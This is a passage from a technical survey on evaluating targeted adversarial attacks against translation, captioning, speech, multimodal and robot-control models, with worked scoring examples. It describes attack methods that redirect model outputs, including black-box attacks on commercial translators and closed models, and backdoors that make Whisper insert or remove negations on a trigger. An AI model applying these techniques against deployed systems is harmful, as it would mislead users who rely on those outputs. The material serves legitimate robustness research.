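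Ebrahimi and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They allowed an edit only if the new word was not in the vocabulary, because changing the German "Nacht" ("night") to "nackt" ("naked") should change the translation. Their rule stops an attack from substituting another real word, but it doesn't keep the original word readable. No translator could recover "competition" from "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", so leaving "competition" out of the translation is not a mistake, but putting "throwaway planet" in its place is.

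### Weighing damage to the input against damage to the output

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an adversarial input should keep its meaning while the output loses its own. They score an attack by adding two numbers:

success = similarity of the altered input to the original + relative fall in translation quality

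The relative fall is the drop in the translation's similarity to a human reference, divided by that similarity before the attack. If the translation improves, the fall counts as zero. An attack succeeds when the total exceeds 1, which means the output has lost a larger share of its score than the input has.

Suppose a translation's similarity to the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.36, a relative fall of 0.40. If the altered input has a similarity of 0.80 to the original, the total is 1.20 and the attack succeeds. If its similarity is 0.50, the total is 0.90 and the attack fails. The output is equally bad in both cases, but in the second the input's similarity fell by 0.50, more than the translation's relative fall of 0.40.

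In one of the paper's examples, three typos in a French sentence about lawsuits reduced the input's similarity to 0.81 and changed the English output to "de plus." The relative fall in measured translation quality was 0.84, for a total of 1.65. In another, typos in "C'était en Juillet 1969" reduced the input's similarity to 0.54, but the measured quality did not fall, so the total was 0.54. The output had still lost the month, changing from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The likely reason the quality score did not fall is that the reference also began with "This is".

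Any similarity measure can supply the numbers. Michel and colleagues chose chrF, which compares short runs of characters, after comparing three automatic measures with human ratings. On French inputs, chrF had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings, against 0.42 for BLEU. They then replaced three words or word pieces per sentence under different restrictions. These are the average results for a transformer that translates Czech into English and works on word pieces:

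| Allowed replacements | Input similarity | Relative fall in output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| One of the ten nearest by embedding | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.86 | 0.17 | 1.03 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the output most, but it damaged the input even more. Swapping letters averaged above 1 in all twelve combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary. The unrestricted attack did so in only one, by less than 0.01, and the nearest-neighbour attack did so in none. Neighbours in embedding space are often poor substitutes. In one example, the nearest-neighbour attack replaced "pourquoi" ("why") with "interrogez" ("interrogate").

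A training experiment supports the view that unrestricted edits change the correct answer. Michel and colleagues trained models only on altered inputs, keeping the original translations as the correct answers. With unrestricted edits, the French–English model's chrF score on clean text fell from 55.7 to 53.4, while with swapped letters it stayed at 55.6. Training on swapped letters also made the model more resistant to that attack, whereas training on unrestricted edits did not. These results would be expected if the model learned wrong translations from many of the unrestricted edits.

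The criterion still has a weakness, because chrF compares spelling. Adding "not" to a long sentence reverses its meaning but barely changes the score. Replacing a word with a good synonym can lower the score much more. Michel and colleagues suggest adapting the score to keyword attacks by checking that the keyword is in the output and that its translation is not in the input. Applied literally, that check would accept the first "police arrest" example, because the input contains "detectives" and "apprehended" instead.

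Adding the two numbers also treats a loss of 0.1 as equivalent in both languages, but Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (2022), found that similarity scores for the same pair of sentences vary widely by language. Two sentences about prostate surgery had a chrF score of 0.89 in English, and their professional translations scored 0.48 in German, 0.96 in Czech and 0.24 in Chinese. To make scores comparable, they converted each one to the English score exceeded by the same share of random text pairs.

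They then tested eight translation systems with a version of Seq2Sick that swaps words without using gradients. Every attack in the study lowered the quality of every system's translations, so all would count as successful if only the output mattered. Judged by its average combined score, this version of Seq2Sick succeeded against two of the eight systems before the conversion and one after it. It scored above 1 on 30% to 34% of individual sentences.

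An attack that chose among up to 1,000 paraphrases of each sentence did better, succeeding against all eight systems and for about 65% of sentences. In its best examples, the translation is clearly wrong. Adding "'s" to a long English sentence about readers criticising *The Times* made one system output German for "The Times is an American actress". The input similarity was 0.99 and the relative fall was 0.89, for a total of 1.88.

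### Leaving the targeted word alone

A sentence-level score can miss the one word that matters to a keyword attack. Wu and colleagues checked that word directly in attacks on an English–Chinese transformer, using a bilingual dictionary to find invalid successes. A success was invalid if the attack inserted a Chinese word by adding one of its English translations to the input, or removed a Chinese word by removing the English word it translated. The last column multiplies the reported success rate by the share of successes that were valid.

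| Attack | Goal | Reported success | Invalid share | Success that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | insert a word | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Targeted Flips | remove a word | 45.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% |
| TextFooler, with gradients | remove a word | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33.1% |
| Random replacement of 30% of tokens | remove a word | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19.4% |

Random replacement, which uses no information about the model, appeared to beat Targeted Flips. An attack that replaces enough of a sentence at random will often replace the word whose translation is supposed to disappear.

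The invalid shares are estimates. A dictionary that lists "police" but not "detectives" would miss the kind of substitution Seq2Sick made in the summaries. It could also reject a valid success when the attack adds an English word that matches the target only in another sense.

To prevent invalid successes, Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter task. The attacker chooses a word in the source sentence and may edit only the other words. The edits must leave none of the chosen word's dictionary translations in the output. The altered sentence should also be fluent and meaningful, since a word may lose its meaning in a garbled sentence.

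TWGA, an attack designed for this task, learns a probability for every possible token at each position, then samples up to 100 altered sentences from these probabilities. A margin loss lowers the scores of the forbidden translations at every output step, and a forward and a backward language model penalise unlikely wording.

On the transformer, TWGA succeeded in 72.9% of 2,263 cases and changed about 12% of the tokens. A version of Seq2Sick that tried to remove the translation succeeded in 47.2%, Targeted Flips in 34.5%, TextFooler in 32.8% and random replacement in 10.6%. TWGA's success rate was 82.8% on a recurrent model, and 57.9% on the transformer when Wu and colleagues used about 54,000 cases. Translation models therefore do make the kind of error that the earlier attacks claimed to find, and an attacker can cause it without changing the targeted word.

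The reported success rates include sentences that do not fully meet the requirement to be meaningful. Human raters judged 100 TWGA examples and found 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. For Seq2Sick, they found 21%, 63% and 16%. The sample contained only sentences on which every attack had succeeded, so the proportions may differ for other sentences. Still, many of the counted successes are sentences whose correct translation is debatable.

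The chosen word can also change meaning even if the attack leaves it in place. For example, if the word is "kicked" and the attack changes "kicked the ball" to "kicked the bucket", a good translation may contain no word for kicking. The task also covers only removal, so it cannot test the goal in the "police arrest" examples, where the attacker wants particular words to appear. A similar rule for insertion would require the attacker to avoid every word that could justify the keyword, including related words and synonyms that a dictionary does not list.

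### Attacks on recent and commercial systems

Researchers have also looked for edits that readers cannot see. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes later work that replaced characters with differently encoded ones meant to look the same. If the text looks unchanged, its correct translation is unchanged too. The thesis also notes that others used Michel and colleagues' similarity measures as a reward for training models to generate attacks.

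Attacks on audio can also avoid this problem. In their targeted attack on the speech translator Seamless, Liu and colleagues added noise to recordings without replacing any of the spoken words. A listener can still hear the original sentence, so a translation such as "Shame on you" is clearly wrong. The attack's success depended on the output language but very little on the language of the recording.

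Recent attacks on text translation are often untargeted. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked Google Translate, Alibaba's translation service and Baidu Translate without access to their internal scores. They trained a small classifier to sort texts into three clusters, then replaced words with synonyms to push each text toward the cluster furthest from its own. They call this step targeted because it aims at a particular cluster, but the attacker doesn't choose the content of the translation.

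For English–French, the best of five altered versions reduced the BLEU score by 27% on Google Translate and 49% on Alibaba's service. For English–Chinese, the reductions were 47% and 64%. The only safeguard for meaning is a weak similarity threshold. The attack stops once similarity falls to 0.94 or below, so the sentence it returns can already be past the limit. In the translation tests, the average similarity was 0.86 to 0.88. BLEU can also fall when a synonym in the input leads to an equally correct one in the output. The figures show that the services' wording is sensitive to synonyms, but they do not measure how often the translations became wrong.

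Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, avoided this difficulty by changing the standard of comparison. They trained a language model to rewrite English sentences to be harder to translate, and judged each new translation against the rewritten sentence instead of the old reference. If a rewrite changes the meaning, the translator has to convey the new meaning. For example, the model turned "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" into "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which doesn't mean quite the same thing but can still be translated correctly.

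This attack is also untargeted. It reduced an automatic quality score for English–Italian translation, averaged over two systems, from 0.63 to 0.48. The rewriting model had trained only on Italian output, but its rewrites also lowered ratings of English–German translations by NLLB, a large multilingual model. Ten German speakers rated these translations 41.3 out of 100 on average, down from 56.5. They also rated the rewritten English less natural, at 60.0 compared with 67.1. Awkward English could therefore be part of why the texts were harder to translate, but among the 50 rewritten texts, ratings of translation quality did not correlate significantly with naturalness or grammaticality.

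## Measuring success when only some output steps are moved

Exact match gives an output with one wrong word a score of zero, the same as an output with every word wrong. Partial-success scores can distinguish these cases, but each misses some kinds of error, and most count words that were already in the output before the attack as successes.

### Six scores for four outputs

Suppose an attacker wants a speech recogniser to output "the meeting starts at nine". Exact match is 1 if the output equals this sentence and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues, in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, also use two scores that compare the output with the target position by position:

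position recall = matching positions / positions the target specifies

position precision = matching positions / specified positions that the output is long enough to reach

The two differ only when the output stops before the last specified position.

The keyword rate is the share of chosen keywords that appear anywhere in the output. For a targeted attack, word error rate is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the target, divided by the number of words in the target, so the attacker wants a low rate. An untargeted attacker wants a high rate against the correct transcript, and Liu and colleagues reached 1.18 with untargeted GhostPrefix clips.

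BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the target, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. If the output is shorter than the target, BLEU also multiplies the result by e^(1 − target length/output length). "The meeting starts at ten" shares four of its five words, three of its four pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word runs with the target. The product of these shares is 1/5, so their geometric mean is the fourth root of 1/5, or about 0.67.

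The table scores four outputs, with "meeting" and "nine" as the keywords.

| Output | Exact match | Position recall | Position precision | Keyword rate | Word error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the meeting starts at | 0 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| so the meeting starts at nine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/2 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| the meeting starts at ten | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
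| nobody says the meeting starts at nine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/2 | 0.4 | 0.61 |

If the attacker wants someone to turn up at nine, only the output that begins with "so" achieves that. It does not rank first outright on any of the six scores.

The position scores can give zero to an output that matches the target except for one extra word at the start, because that word shifts all the others. They also ignore anything after the last specified position. If the target is "The meeting starts at nine", the output "The meeting starts at nine is a rumour" has a recall and precision of 1, unless the end-of-sequence token counts as a position. An output consisting only of "the" also has a precision of 1, even though it omits the rest of the target.

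The keyword rate ignores all the words around the keywords, so adding "nobody says" to the output doesn't change it. Word error rate handles shifts well but weights every edit equally. If the target is "the meeting starts at nine", adding a harmless "so", dropping "nine", replacing it with another time, and inserting "never" before "starts" each give an error rate of 0.2.

BLEU gives its highest score to the output with no time in it. It also penalizes paraphrases heavily. "A meeting begins at nine" shares no three-word run with the target, so its BLEU score is zero unless the implementation adds a small correction for empty counts. Two related scores, ROUGE and METEOR, penalize paraphrases less. ROUGE puts more weight on how much of the target appears in the output, and METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms. Both still measure overlap, so a single "not" barely changes either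 score, as with chrF.

Keyword matching and word error rate together measure success better than either score alone. In the table, only the output with "so" has both keywords and a word error rate of 0.2. But "the meeting never starts at nine" would pass the same test, even though "never" reverses the meaning, so a person or a model also has to check what the output means.

Studies of image attacks on commercial language models often use another language model to measure partial success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) asks a judging model to rate the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, and to keep the score high when one text adds information without contradicting the other. With that instruction, the judge should score "so" and "nobody says" differently. Whether an attack counts as a success then depends on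 the threshold, which can be low. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) counts any similarity above 0.3 as a success.

### How many keywords have to match

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* measures success at three levels of strictness. It labels each target image with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and reports how often the model's description matches at least one, more than half, or all of them.

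The level makes a large difference. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) compares its attack, FOA-Attack, with the earlier M-Attack on GPT-4o, using three keywords per image:

| Attack | At least one keyword | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 76% | 27% |

FOA-Attack is 12% better in relative terms by the loosest standard and about twice as good by the strictest. A paper could claim a nearly perfect attack by reporting only the first column, or a fairly resistant model by reporting only the last.

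Adding up the three published columns gives the average number of keywords matched per image, because an image with two matches counts once in the first column and once in the second. The averages are 1.49 of 3 for M-Attack and 1.95 of 3 for FOA-Attack, or keyword rates of 50% and 65%. The average alone would not show how rarely all three keywords appear together.

These attacks still work on newer models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 40% to 60%. They report keyword rates alongside success rates.

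### What failed caption attacks got right

Published averages can also show how close the failures came. A successful attack has a position precision of exactly 1, so

average precision = success rate + (1 − success rate) × average precision among failures

and therefore

average precision among failures = (average precision − success rate) / (1 − success rate)

The table applies this to the caption attacks by Xu and colleagues, who fixed the words at chosen positions and sometimes left others free.

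| Model and method | Free words | Exact success | Average precision | Precision among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, summing | 0 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 36% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, margin | 0 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 44% |
| Show-and-Tell, summing | 0 | 44.0% | 67.6% | 42% |
| Show-and-Tell, margin | 0 | 49.2% | 74.4% | 50% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, summing | 3 | 56.0% | 85.6% | 67% |

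On Show-and-Tell, the summing method got 67.6% of words right on average. If each word were right independently with that probability, a ten-word caption would be completely right only about 2% of the time (0.676¹⁰ ≈ 0.02), but the actual rate was 44%. The correct words are therefore concentrated in certain captions. Few captions score near the 67.6% average, which mostly combines perfect captions with much poorer ones.

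This clustering has two likely causes. Some combinations of photograph and target are easier than others, and for those all the words tend to come out right. Also, in an autoregressive model, one wrong word makes later mistakes more likely. We can't tell from the averages how much each cause contributes, but a breakdown of failures by the position of the first wrong word would help.

The 42% average among failures has the same problem. Every failed caption might have about four correct words in ten, or half of them might have eight or nine and the rest almost none. An attacker would care about the difference, since a caption with one wrong word may be good enough.

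Leaving three words free cut the exact success rate to 56.0%, but average precision on the fixed words fell only to 85.6%, and failed attacks still got two thirds of those words right. Most of these failures seem to have been near misses, whereas the few failed attacks on full captions missed most of the target.

With a single fixed word, recall is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so average recall must equal the success rate. Most of Xu and colleagues' results pass this check. But for the margin method on the captioning model SCST, they report a success rate of 56.9% and a recall of 65.0%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or calculated differently.

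### Overlap that was there before the attack

Some of the matching words would have matched without the attack. The targets are captions that the same model wrote for other photographs, and such captions have a lot in common. Most start with "a", so the first word already matches if the original caption does too.

Xu and colleagues' tests with heavier penalties on the perturbation show how much this might matter. These are the results for full captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell with the summing method:

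| Average perturbation | Exact success | Average precision | Precision among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.28 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 36% |
| 1.69 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 41.3% | 58.3% | 29% |
| 0.27 | 1.2% | 21.3% | 20% |

In the last row, the perturbation is about a sixteenth of its size in the first row, and the attack almost never works. Yet a fifth of the words are in the right place. Either the weak perturbation moved some of them there, or they were already there before the attack.

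Xu and colleagues do not report precision for the unattacked captions, which would settle the question. Two examples in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* give a rough idea. One attack changed "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" to "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The original caption already matched the target at two of the target's ten positions, with "a" at the first and "on" at the sixth. The other attack changed "A man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court" to "A woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom", where the original matched at one of the target's eight positions.

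The starting precision was therefore 20% in one case and 12.5% in the other. If the average lay in that range, the weakest attack closed only about 2% to 10% of the gap between the starting precision and 100%. Two examples are far too few to establish the average, but they suggest that most of the 21.3% was overlap with the unattacked caption. Some of the exact successes may also have required no change to the image, since captioning models often give similar photographs the same caption and the paper does not mention excluding targets that matched the original caption.

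The same correction applies to failures on Show-and-Tell. If the failed attacks started at a precision of 20%, their final precision of 42% means they gained 22 of the 80 possible percentage points, or about 28%. The true figure could be higher, because targets that overlap more with the original caption are probably easier to reach, so the failed attacks would have started below 20%.

Overlap scores also have high baselines. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* describes the captions from its failed attacks as highly correlated with the targets. With a weight of c = 10 on the attack loss, these captions had a BLEU-1 score (which counts only single words) of 0.73 and a BLEU-4 score (the full version defined above) of 0.42. Raising c to 10,000 made the perturbations about seven times as large but left both scores almost unchanged.

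Judging these numbers requires knowing what unrelated captions score, which another experiment in the paper estimates. The experiment applied perturbations built on Show-and-Tell to Show-Attend-and-Tell and compared the resulting captions with both the original captions and the targets. It also compared the two models' captions for the same unaltered photographs, to estimate the most agreement one could expect between them. The last column of the table uses the similarity to the original caption as the floor and the agreement between models as the ceiling.

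| Score | Similarity to original caption | Similarity to target | Agreement between models | Share of the range covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.339 | 0.534 | 0.649 | 63% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.066 | 0.245 | 0.352 | 63% |
| ROUGE | 0.328 | 0.507 | 0.604 | 65% |
| METEOR | 0.110 | 0.232 | 0.300 | 64% |

The four raw similarities to the target range from 0.23 to 0.53, but when each is measured between a floor and a ceiling, the transferred attacks covered a little under two thirds of the range in all four cases. The paper concludes that the remaining difference comes mostly from the mismatch between the two models, but by this estimate the attacks still missed about a third of the possible movement. The floor is only a proxy. Where an attack failed to transfer, the caption stayed close to the original, which raises the floor and makes the share covered look smaller than it was.

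### Progress and collateral change

A general way to remove the head start is to measure progress from the starting output, as Zhang and colleagues did for forecasts. If d₀ is the distance between the unattacked output and the target, and d₁ is the distance after the attack, then

progress = (d₀ − d₁) / d₀

The formula works with any distance, including word error rate or one minus a similarity.

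For example, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) attacks models that describe images and reports the similarity between the description and the target text. On the model UniDiffuser, M-Attack raised the average similarity from 0.42, the score for descriptions of the unattacked images, to 0.55. The distance to a similarity of 1 fell from 0.58 to 0.45, so progress was only 22%, although the final score alone suggests about half.

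How to interpret the four sentences about the meeting also depends on the starting output. If the recogniser originally produced "please water the plants today", its word error rate against the target was 1.0, and an attack that yields "the meeting starts at ten" has made 80% progress. If the recogniser originally produced "the meeting starts at ten", an attack that yields the same sentence has made no progress, although four of the five words match the target.

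In that second case, the attacker wants to change one word and keep four. Progress over the whole sentence is then a poor guide:

| Attacked output | Progress by word error rate | "Nine" in place of "ten" | Edits to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| the meeting starts at | 0 | no | 0 |
| so the meeting starts at nine | 0 | yes | 1 |
| the meeting starts at ten | 0 | no | 0 |
| nobody says the meeting starts at nine | −1 | yes | 2 |

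The output with "so" scores 0, the same as no attack, because the extra word cancels out the corrected one. The last two columns separate the two effects. Computing them requires first aligning the outputs, using the same minimum set of edits that gives the word error rate, because otherwise the shift caused by "so" would look like a change to every word.

For numerical outputs, the matching measure of collateral change is

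collateral change = average over kept steps of |attacked output − unattacked output|

For text, the equivalent is the number of edits to the kept words, divided by the number of kept words. In the table, it is 1/4 for "so" and 2/4 for "nobody says".

An attacker who wants to change some steps and keep others needs both measures, because an attack that rewrites the whole output can still make perfect progress on the targeted steps, and one that does nothing causes no collateral change. Merging the two into one distance hides the difference between an attack that moves the targeted steps too little and one that also moves the others. Suppose the goal is again to raise only step 5 of a ten-step forecast by 1.0. One attack raises step 5 by 0.9 and each of the other nine steps by 0.3. Another raises step 5 by 0.09 and changes nothing else. Both reduce the Euclidean distance to the target from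 1.0 to about 0.91, so both have a progress of about 0.09 over the whole forecast. Measured separately, the first attack has a progress of 0.9 on step 5 and a collateral change of 0.3, while the second has a progress of 0.09 and no collateral change.

Measuring collateral change against the unattacked output avoids counting the model's ordinary mistakes as effects of the attack. Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026), in *GhostWord*, make a similar correction for a backdoor that swaps one word of a transcript. They count a success if the attacker's word appears at the chosen position, and they avoid target words that the clean transcript already contains. They compute the word error rate on the surrounding words with and without the attack. On English speech, the rate for Whisper Small rose from 16.4% to 18.1%. Reporting only the 18.1% would attribute errors to the attack that were mostly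 present without it.

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), another backdoor study, scores only the words the attacker wanted to edit. The attack trains Whisper to add or remove a negation when a particular person speaks, which usually changes only one or two tokens. The edit appeared in 35.0% of the clips where it was possible. The unmodified model scored 3.4% on the same test, presumably because some transcription differences happened to look like the edit. An edit this small would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary errors in a word error rate over the whole transcript.

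Average progress can be misleading when d₀ is small for some attacks. If one attack reduces the distance from 1.0 to 0.2 and another raises it from 0.2 to 0.4, their progress scores are 0.8 and −1. The average is −0.1, even though the total distance fell from 1.2 to 0.6, a progress of 0.5. Dividing the total reduction by the total starting distance is more stable than averaging the ratios, and a median also limits the effect of a few extreme cases. If d₀ is zero, the model already outputs the target, so the case should not count as an attack.

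### Which attempts to count

Every success rate also depends on which attempts the denominator includes. Some targets may be impossible for a model to produce, and failure to reach them reflects the limits of the model's abilities more than its resistance to attack.

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on models that turn a written instruction and camera images into robot movements. The attacker makes a small change to the instruction so that the robot carries out a different task. In one example, misspelling "stove" makes the robot put a bowl on a plate instead of the stove. Because many sequences of movements lead to the same result, the study scores the final position of the objects, not the individual steps. An attack counts as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task and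 fails the original one.

Before attacking, the team gave each robot the attacker's task as a plain instruction and kept only the episodes in which the robot could do both that task and the original one. The third column below gives the team's success rate on those episodes. The last column gives an estimated rate over all episodes, counting the excluded ones as failures.

| Model | Does the original task when asked | Does the attacker's task when asked | Attack success, counted episodes | Attack success, all episodes |
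|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 42% to 64% |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 41% to 63% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 84% to 89% |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 72% to 76% |

The estimates are ranges because the paper does not give the share of episodes in which both tasks work. For OpenVLA, that share must be between 45.9% (76.5% + 69.4% − 100%) and 69.4%. The published rates are also averages over four groups of tasks, so the ranges are approximate.

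The models rank differently depending on the denominator. On the counted episodes, OpenVLA is easier to redirect than VLA-0. Over all episodes, an attacker would succeed more often against VLA-0, because OpenVLA often can't do the attacker's task. The rate on counted episodes measures how well the attack can steer a capable model, and the rate over all episodes measures how often an attacker with a random target would succeed. A less capable model can therefore look safer by the second measure without being more resistant to the attack.

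Researchers could run similar checks on other sequence models. For a speech recogniser, they could play a clear reading of the target sentence and see whether the model transcribes it correctly. For a translation system, they could look for an ordinary sentence that it translates as the target. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* needs no such check, because its targets are the model's own captions. Passing such a test shows that some input produces the target, but not that a small perturbation of the attacker's chosen input can do so.

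Average perturbation size needs the same care because papers calculate it differently. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* averages over successful attacks only, while Xu and colleagues average over all attempts. If hard cases need larger perturbations, an attack that fails on them will have a smaller average under the first rule than one that succeeds on them.

### What a paper should report

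- The exact-match rate over all attempts and over targets that the model can produce when asked directly, with the number of attempts in each group.
- A score by position and a score that allows for shifts, such as position recall and word error rate against the target.
- The same scores for the unattacked outputs.
- Progress on the targeted steps and collateral change on the others, both measured from the unattacked output.
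- The spread of partial scores among failures, and success rates by output position.
- Perturbation sizes for successful and failed attempts, and for text, how much of the input's meaning survives, as Michel and colleagues proposed.
- A random sample of complete outputs, including failures, so that readers can spot a "nobody says" that the scores missed.

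## How these attacks differ from attacks on single-label classifiers

Cheng and colleagues concluded from their attacks on translation and summarisation that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than image classifiers. They did not attack a classifier themselves, but compared their results with published ones. Their explanation rests on three claims:

- If every possible output counts as a label, a sequence model has an almost infinite number of labels. Classifiers of handwritten digits have 10, and classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, have 1,000.
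- A chosen sequence therefore occupies almost none of the space that the attacker has to search.
- Text consists of separate words, so the attacker cannot make changes too small to notice.

*Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* makes the same argument about the number of possible captions.

### Many outputs, few choices per step

To force a ten-word output from a model with a 10,000-word vocabulary and greedy decoding, an attacker has to make each target word outscore the 9,999 other words at its step. That is 99,990 comparisons in total, about 100 times the 999 needed for a classifier with 1,000 labels, so by this count the sequence is about 100 times as hard to force as the label. There are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word outputs, 10³⁷ times the number of labels, but the attacker doesn't have to outscore each one separately. Speech attacks support the lower estimate, since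 Carlini and Wagner's attack made DeepSpeech output every phrase they tried.

Cheng and colleagues' own results also suggest that the number of possible outputs is a poor guide to how hard a model is to attack. Their one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate on a transformer that works on word pieces than on their recurrent model, although both models have an almost unlimited number of possible outputs.

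A target that occupies a tiny share of the input space can still be close to the original input. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, with weights of 0.5 or −0.5, changing 10,000 input values by 0.01 each raises the score by 50 if every change has the right sign. If the signs are random, the score typically moves by only about 0.5. If the target needs a rise of 10, fewer than one in 10⁸⁶ random perturbations would reach it, but an attacker choosing the signs can reach it with changes of only 0.002 per value.

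In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) tested something similar on an ordinary image classifier by searching for a single perturbation that, added to many different images, would move each one to its own randomly chosen class out of 1,000. For 160 images, only one of the 10⁴⁸⁰ possible combinations of classes meets this goal. The attack nevertheless succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160 after 200 optimisation steps.

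The perturbations were larger than attacks on image classifiers usually allow, so the experiment does not show that the target combination was close to the original input. The classifier also processed each image separately, so one prediction could not affect another. The result still shows that an attacker can find a target that occupies a tiny fraction of the output space.

### Text is hard to attack with labels too

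Text classifiers also face the problem of discrete words, because it concerns the input. In *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, Qaraei and Babbar (2021) attacked two models that assign several labels to each document. They used datasets with 13,330 and 30,938 possible labels, and allowed the attack to replace up to 10% of a document's words.

Removing a correct label from the model's top predictions succeeded in 84% to 97% of cases. In an article about a system of shorthand, replacing "executives" with "companies" pushed the label "shorthand" from the top five to seventh place. Adding a chosen label was much harder and succeeded in about 2%, 2%, 37% and 49% of cases across the four combinations of model and dataset. Qaraei and Babbar explain that an attacker can remove a label by replacing words already in the document, but to add one, the attacker has to find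 suitable new words in a very large vocabulary.

The table compares these results with attacks described earlier.

| Input | Target: a label | Target: a sequence or part of one |
|---|---|---|
| Images or sound | almost 100% for a chosen image label | 95.8% for a chosen caption, 100% for a chosen transcript |
| Text | 2% to 49% for one added label | 99.8% for one keyword in a summary, 43.0% for three |

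The table doesn't give a precise ranking of the tasks, because the success criteria differ and because Qaraei and Babbar's attack used only the models' output scores, while Seq2Sick used gradients. Cheng and colleagues compared text sequences with image labels, which changes both the input and the output. When the input is an image or a recording, attackers have made models output chosen sequences nearly as reliably as chosen labels.

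### What makes a target hard to reach

Four factors explain these results better than the number of possible outputs does: whether the input is continuous or discrete, how many output steps the attacker constrains, how freely the attacker can change the input, and how well the target fits what the model tends to write.

Large language models are also sequence models, and researchers have attacked them by choosing target outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how the number of constrained steps affects such attacks on several small language models. The attacker controlled the internal vectors at some of the input positions and tried to force the model to output a sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence the attack could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of controlled positions, by 24 to 128 tokens per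 position depending on the model.

Doubling the length of a target squares the number of possible outputs, but in Fort's tests it required only about twice as much control over the input. Fort did not limit the size of the perturbations, so the tests do not show how much larger they have to be for a longer target.

Fort also attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing input tokens instead of changing their vectors. Forcing each output token took about eight replaced input tokens, so replacing a token was about 200 times less effective than changing its vector. Both tests used the same model and kind of target, so the number of possible outputs cannot explain the difference.

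Much of the gap between the two attacks seems to come from how many options each attack has. Choosing one of about 50,000 tokens takes about 16 bits, while the vector at one position holds 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 500 times as many bits. The two attacks also used different search methods, which may explain part of the gap.

An attacker who can replace one input token has 50,000 choices, which can produce at most 50,000 different outputs. There are 2.5 billion possible two-token outputs, so one replacement cannot be enough to force every pair the attacker might choose. That requires at least two replacements, and Fort needed about 17 to succeed half the time.

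Speech is so exposed because, by the same count, the attacker has far more possible perturbations than the model has possible outputs. One second of audio has 16,000 samples. Even if the attacker could only raise each sample by a fixed amount, lower it by that amount or leave it alone, there would be about 10⁷⁶⁰⁰ perturbations. DeepSpeech outputs 50 labels per second, which allows fewer than 10⁷⁵ label sequences.

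An attacker who can alter only part of the input has less freedom to choose the output. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. It found that an attacker limited to a small patch can usually produce relatively few label maps, and so cannot force an arbitrary one.

### Targets that the model would not normally write

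Most captioning attacks use target captions that the model has already written for other images, so they don't test how much it matters whether a target resembles the model's usual captions. Xu and colleagues ran a small test with less usual targets, passive sentences and sentences with relative (attributive) clauses. The attack succeeded only once, when Show-Attend-and-Tell produced a passive sentence.

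Xu and colleagues give one example of each kind and do not report how many attempts they made. They conclude that captioning systems are less flexible than people, but the attack's search could also have caused the failures.

Their untargeted attack, however, showed that the models are not confined to well-formed active sentences. It lowered the probability of the original caption without choosing a replacement, and in both published examples the new caption was ungrammatical. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, still outputs a valid label when it is wrong. Pushing a captioning model away from its usual output may be much easier than leading it to one particular unusual sentence.

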